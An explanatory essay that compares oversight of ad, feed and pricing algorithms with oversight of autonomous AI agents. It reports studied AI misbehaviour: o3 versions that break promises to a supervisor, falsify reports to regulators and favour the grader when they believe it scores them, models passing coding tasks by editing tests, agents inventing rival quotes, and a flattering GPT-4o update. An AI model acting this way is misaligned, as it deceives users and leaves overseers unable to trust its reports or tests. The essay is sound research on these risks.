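Lawsuits can force changes, but slowly. In August 2026, during a federal trial, Meta settled claims by dozens of US states that its apps harmed children. *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (NPR, 2026) and *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms* (Deese, 2026) put the total at about $17 billion. Virginia's attorney general said the result had taken five years of work (Nwoko, *Virginia attorney general says $17B Meta settlement will keep children safe*, 2026).

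In *Statement on Meta's Landmark Settlement with the US Government*, Kelly Stonelake (2026), a former Meta director who became a whistleblower, welcomes the changes to Meta's products more than the money. The changes include a default limit of two hours a day for teenagers, fewer notifications and the option of a chronological feed. In *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement is a Bad Deal for Teens*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Greene (2026) argues that the settlement is bad for all users, especially teenagers.

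It is too early to tell whether the changes help. Meta could comply with a two-hour limit without changing what its software selects during those two hours. A chronological feed also has drawbacks. In the 2020 election experiment, it showed people more content from untrustworthy sources.

Regulators can require checks in advance, but only within their own borders. When Taiwan made platforms verify advertisers, Meta's software showed the blocked ads more often in other countries.

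### What each check needs and who pays

| Check | What it needs | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Standing holdout | Random assignment for months or years | The platform, in lost revenue |
| Long-run ad study | Random assignment for about three months | The platform, and users who see the extra ads |
| Rule chosen from past tests | Records of many randomised tests | The platform, mostly in staff time |
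| Questionnaire | Users willing to answer | Users, through interruptions |
| Guardrail | A measure of the harm and authority to stop a launch | Teams whose harmless changes it blocks |
| Academic audit | Outside data or test accounts | Universities and research funders |
| Leak | An insider with documents | The insider |
| Lawsuit or regulation | Evidence and legal authority | The public at first, then the company or its customers |

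Companies can run the most informative checks, but a bad result would put their own revenue at risk. Google cut its mobile ads when its own figures showed that doing so would benefit the company in the long run. None of the company checks above would have protected women who never saw a job ad, because the company loses little when those women don't apply.

Outsiders have more reason to look for such harms but usually can't assign people at random or stop a launch. The housing settlement let a court enforce results, but Guidehouse checked them using Meta's totals and ran no ads of its own. Independent tests can be cheap. The 36 pairs of ads that showed the system's effect on reach and price had a budget of $20 per ad, or $1,440 in all.

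## How far the record applies to autonomous AI agents

An autonomous AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that plans and carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as email, a web browser or a code editor. Developers judge agents by stand-in measures too, such as tests passed or customer complaints closed. AI researchers disagree about how much the people who oversee such agents can learn from the history of automated ads, feeds and pricing.

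### The case for the comparison

In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, Vendrov and Nixon estimated in 2019 that people spent 2.4 billion hours a day on services such as Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, or 100 million years of human time every year. If bad recommendations make that time 1% worse than it could be, people lose the equivalent of a million years of healthy life annually. The 1% is a guess, and Vendrov has "very low confidence" that the calculations he built on such figures mean anything.

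Thousands of engineers work on recommenders to raise clicks, time spent and daily users, which Vendrov and Nixon consider only weakly related to what users care about. Good human feedback is scarce, and intelligence agencies and companies constantly try to manipulate the rankings. Developers of more capable AI will face similar difficulties, and researchers can test remedies on millions of recommender users now. Because recommenders serve mainly as a place to practise, the argument doesn't depend on their having done great harm. Vendrov and Nixon also warn that a remedy that works on recommenders might fail on more capable AI after it has already persuaded people to trust such systems.

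The way companies repair recommenders is another reason to compare them with autonomous agents. In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell describe how staff notice a problem such as clickbait, train software to recognise it from human-labelled examples, and then change the ranking to show less of it. They call this practice "fundamentally reactive". It deals with problems one at a time, often after they have spread, and only if designers happen to see them. A repair can also create a problem that is harder to measure. For example, ranking by time spent in the app may reduce clickbait but increase addiction.

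Outsiders see even less. Narayanan writes in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* that researchers are far from being able to observe the feedback loops between people and algorithms, partly because platforms give them too little access.

*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) applies the history of recommender systems to chatbots. It argues that developers should study the cumulative effects of long use as well as the helpfulness of each answer, and shouldn't measure success only by engagement or continued use. OpenAI's GPT-4o update illustrates the danger of relying on those measures, because it flattered users and brought them back more often.

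### Three objections

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that alignment concerns systems that act deliberately and plan in situations they haven't met before, and that recommenders don't do this. In the discussion under Vendrov and Nixon's essay, one of the two called this the real crux and replied that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning can carry out new, complex sequences of actions. Shah answered that most such systems are better described as repeating what worked in the past. He allowed for a few possible exceptions, such as AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go.

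Shah also found the evidence of harm weak, and was not convinced either way about whether recommenders were a major problem. The essay was updated in October 2021 with a note conceding that the evidence was "quite weak and speculative".

Others hold that companies chose these outcomes, so the record concerns incentives and not machines. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it also respects the goals of everyone it affects. In one of its examples, a developer builds a recommender to maximise engagement, finds that it sharply increases political polarisation, and leaves it running. The software did what its operator asked, so this is a failure of social alignment only. Brookings' *@elonmusk and @twitter* similarly describes engagement ranking as very effective at earning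 a profit, potentially at the public's expense.

Another objection is that people picked the famous cases because they went wrong. Eevee (2020), in *How strong is the evidence of unaligned AI systems causing harm?*, worried that a well-known list of technology's harms left out studies that found no harm, and asked for an analysis that included both kinds of study. Someone replying to the post added that harms from current systems are a poor argument about the dangers of much more powerful ones.

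### Eleven cases under the four questions

The table sorts the main cases by the four questions from the start: whether software optimized a measure automatically, whether it found a way to do so that its owner had not chosen, whether a separate measure showed harm to the goal, and whether nobody could see the harm while it happened.

| Case | Whose goal suffered | Automatic pursuit | Unchosen route | Harm measured separately | Nobody could see |
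|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earwax ads | Websites' | Yes | Probably | No | No |
| eBay's search ads | eBay's | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes, until the trial |
| Racial skew in Facebook's ads | The public's | Yes | Yes | Yes | Debatable |
| Scam ads on Meta | Users' | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Angry political posts on Twitter | Users' | Yes | Probably | Yes | No |
| Facebook's 2018 ranking change | The public's | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
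| Bedtime campaign | The platform's | Yes | Probably | Yes | No |
| German petrol margins | Drivers' | Yes | Unproven | Yes | Yes |
| RealPage's rent software | Tenants' | Yes | Allegedly not | Not shown | No |
| Bing's faulty experiment | Microsoft's | No | No | Yes | No |
| Flattering GPT-4o update | OpenAI's and users' | Yes, in training | Yes | Partly | No |

No case gets a clear yes on all four questions, but two come close. The German petrol stations would qualify if their software learned to keep prices high, but people may have programmed it with rules that had the same effect. The racial skew in Facebook's ads qualifies if the last question is read loosely. Outside researchers had to build special audiences to detect the skew, but the company later estimated users' race itself, so its staff could have checked for it.

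The last question rules out most of the others, because usually somebody could see the harm but lacked the power or the will to stop it.

### What later evidence has changed

The evidence of harm has improved since Shah criticized it. Audits have measured the skew in ad delivery, economists have measured petrol margins, and a seven-week experiment on X found that a ranked feed can shift political opinions. But his doubts about the larger claims have held up, since experiments that changed only the ranking found little or no effect on well-being or hostility between political parties.

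*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) goes further than this evidence allows. In response to the charge of a weak track record, it states that recommenders have measurably increased polarisation, citing the study by Milli and colleagues among others. That study recorded users' reactions to individual posts, not lasting changes in their views. The paper also argues that by the time a harm is undeniable, people may depend on the technology so much that it is hard to change. This is a reason to act early, but it doesn't show that the harm is coming.

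Shah's description of recommenders has also held up, since researchers have seen them steer users towards more profitable preferences only in simulations. Language-model agents, however, do plan. In the vending simulations, models made up rival quotes to get a discount. The difference Shah pointed to is therefore real, but it no longer separates the recommender industry from the agent industry. *AgentRecommender* (2026), for example, proposes recommenders made of language-model agents that work on the user's behalf.

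Agents can also build recommenders. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), researchers gave agents 359 news articles, 46% of them labelled as misinformation, and asked for a program that would pick 50 articles from a new set of 90. The most popular articles were mostly misinformation. Half of the new set was misinformation, so even a perfect filter would have had to pick five misinformation articles, while a program that favoured misinformation could pick all 45. A program that ranks by clicks can't check for misinformation unless someone gives it a way to measure it. These agents had the labels and could test how much misinformation their program picked, but they could also ignore what they found.

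The objection about incentives fits seven of the eleven cases, in which the harm fell on people other than the system's operator, but it doesn't explain the other four. eBay gained nothing from ads that brought no sales, and the short-video platform wanted its users to go to bed. In Surge AI's *How Could Facebook Align its ML Systems to Human Values?* (2022), a former employee of Facebook, YouTube and Twitter recalls that pursuing engagement once made the restaurant chain Hooters the top Facebook search result for restaurants in Houston. Surge AI sells human ratings of AI systems, so it has an interest in such stories, but it is hard to see why Facebook would have wanted that result.

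The effects of a company's incentives are also difficult to separate from those of its algorithms. *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (Stray, 2020) treats the company and its algorithms as one system that optimises. In 2016, YouTube's engineers found about 150 changes that increased viewing time, some by as little as 0.2%. If each had added only that much, together they would have raised it by 35%. People chose these changes, but they used a single measure to do so, as a program would.

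YouTube chose to stop recommending tabloid-style videos, such as one whose thumbnail showed a baby in a pot on a stove. It kept the policy even though viewing time was down by half a per cent after three weeks. After three months, viewing time was higher than before the change.

The objection about selection remains strong against any claim about how often these systems fail. In studies of complete sets of tests, such as Netflix's study of 200 of its own, short-run measures mostly pointed in the right direction. The record also omits undiscovered problems, which biases it in the other direction. Collections of agents' misbehaviour have the same weakness. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that offered awards for clear examples of agents pursuing unintended goals. The contest received 295 submissions in five weeks, and nine won awards. Such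 a contest can show what misbehaviour agents are capable of, but not how often it occurs.

### Behaviour that depends on the grader

Unlike a program that raises click rates, a language model has learned from documents about how companies train and test AI, so it can form expectations about the process that scores it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether such expectations change what a model does. The paper is by researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research.

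A model is reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes will be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. Ordinary tests can't reveal this, because a reward-seeking model and a well-aligned one behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developer intended.

The researchers therefore made two copies of a model and trained them on thousands of invented memos, news articles and other documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards double quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. The other learned the reverse. Both then wrote code, and the researchers compared

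share of programs with double quotes in copy 1 − share with double quotes in copy 2

If the shares were 70% and 30%, the difference would be 40 points in the grader's favour. The difference would be negative for a model that followed the leadership. The documents had to cover both parties because models that learned only one party's preference tended to assume the others shared it.

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The results changed little between versions when the documents set two of the other parties against each other, so later versions had not just become more responsive to the documents in general.

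The researchers then tested the model's honesty. It had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by breaking that promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often each version of the model broke its promise.

| | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
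|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late version | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

After training, broken promises fell from 24% to 9% among o3 models that expected a reward for honesty, but more than doubled among those that expected a reward for finishing. An evaluator who tested only the first group would conclude that training had made o3 more honest. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

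Training that rewards cheating appears to strengthen the tendency. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks that they could pass by editing the tests. On one feature of coding style, the average difference in the grader's favour was 86 points for one of these models, compared with 33 for its original version, and 15 points for the other, compared with 2.

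The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the increase in reward-seeking was weaker or uncertain on some tests. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust the documents and the training many times to get reliable results, so finding no effect in a new model would mean little. Some models recognised such tests and picked the answer they thought the evaluators wanted. The study is good evidence that reward-seeking can grow during training, but it doesn't show how common it is in released models.

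The record of ads, feeds and prices contains nothing like an AI agent that behaves differently when it is audited. Facebook's delivery software, for example, sent ads to a skewed audience whether or not anyone was auditing it.

### How the conditions of oversight differ

| | Ad, feed and pricing systems | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Possible actions | Usually a list of ads, posts or prices | Anything their tools allow |
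| Speed | Up to billions of decisions a day | Fewer decisions, but often many steps before a person looks |
| Expectations about the overseer | None known | Measured in versions of o3 |
| Holdout | Usually possible | Possible for repeated tasks, not for unique ones |
| Undoing an action | Often possible, with some lasting effects | Depends on the action |

The number of possible actions affects whether people can inspect them all. Someone can look at every option available to a program that chooses among 20 ads. An agent that chooses among 20 actions at each of ten steps has about ten trillion possible plans, which is too many for anyone to inspect.

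The difference in speed makes agents somewhat easier to oversee than ad systems. A person can approve an agent's most important steps, such as payments, but nobody can read billions of ad decisions a day.

Holdouts work for agents that do the same job repeatedly. A company could randomly send some customer complaints to an agent and the rest to its staff, then compare the results. It can't do this for a single merger negotiation. Even with repeated tasks, rare failures may not appear in a trial. If an agent does something harmful once in 10,000 tasks, there is a 90% chance that a trial of 1,000 tasks will include no examples. A feed with the same failure rate and a billion views a day would produce 100,000 examples daily.

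A platform can usually restore an old ranking, as OpenAI restored an old model, although users of X kept following the accounts that the ranked feed had led them to. An agent's draft is easy to discard, but an email it has sent or a file it has deleted without a backup can't be recovered. Fixing problems after they spread, as recommender companies do, is therefore riskier with agents.

### Which lessons carry over

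Some lessons hold whichever side is right. A rise in a proxy doesn't show whether the goal itself has improved, so any system that pursues a proxy needs a separate measure of the goal. Someone who doesn't profit from the system needs access to its records, just as economists had access to German petrol prices. Someone also needs the authority to act on a warning, which OpenAI's testers lacked. If incentives are the main cause, access and authority matter most, because an agent that perfectly serves its operator can still harm everyone else.

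Other lessons apply to agents only if agents resemble recommenders. One is that a system that passes a check will behave the same way when nobody is checking. That is reasonable to assume about a program that ranks posts, but not about a model like the late version of o3. Another is that short tests usually predict long-run results, but the evidence for this comes from changes to websites and apps. Vendrov and Nixon's hope that remedies developed on recommenders will work on more capable AI also depends on this resemblance.

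An experiment could help settle the disagreement. Suppose a company scores an agent by the number of customer complaints it closes, and phones some of the customers a week later to ask whether their problem was solved. Researchers could use the method of Højmark and colleagues to train two copies of the agent on documents stating that managers want problems solved. One copy would also learn that the phone calls affect its score, and the other that they don't. If both copies wrongly closed 10% of complaints, the agent would be failing much as a recommender does, and the record would be a good guide. If instead the rate was only 1% for the copy that expected the calls to affect its score, Shah's distinction would matter a great deal, because the agent's conduct would depend on what it believed about its overseer.

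Separating the effects of incentives from those of the software requires a different comparison, between companies that run similar software but earn money differently. In a comment on Vendrov and Nixon's essay, someone who works on Netflix's recommender pointed out that Netflix earns money from subscriptions rather than viewing time. If incentives explain most of the failures, subscription services should have fewer of them than ad-funded services. Likewise, AI agents should keep marking unsolved complaints as resolved mainly at companies that save money when a complaint goes unsolved.
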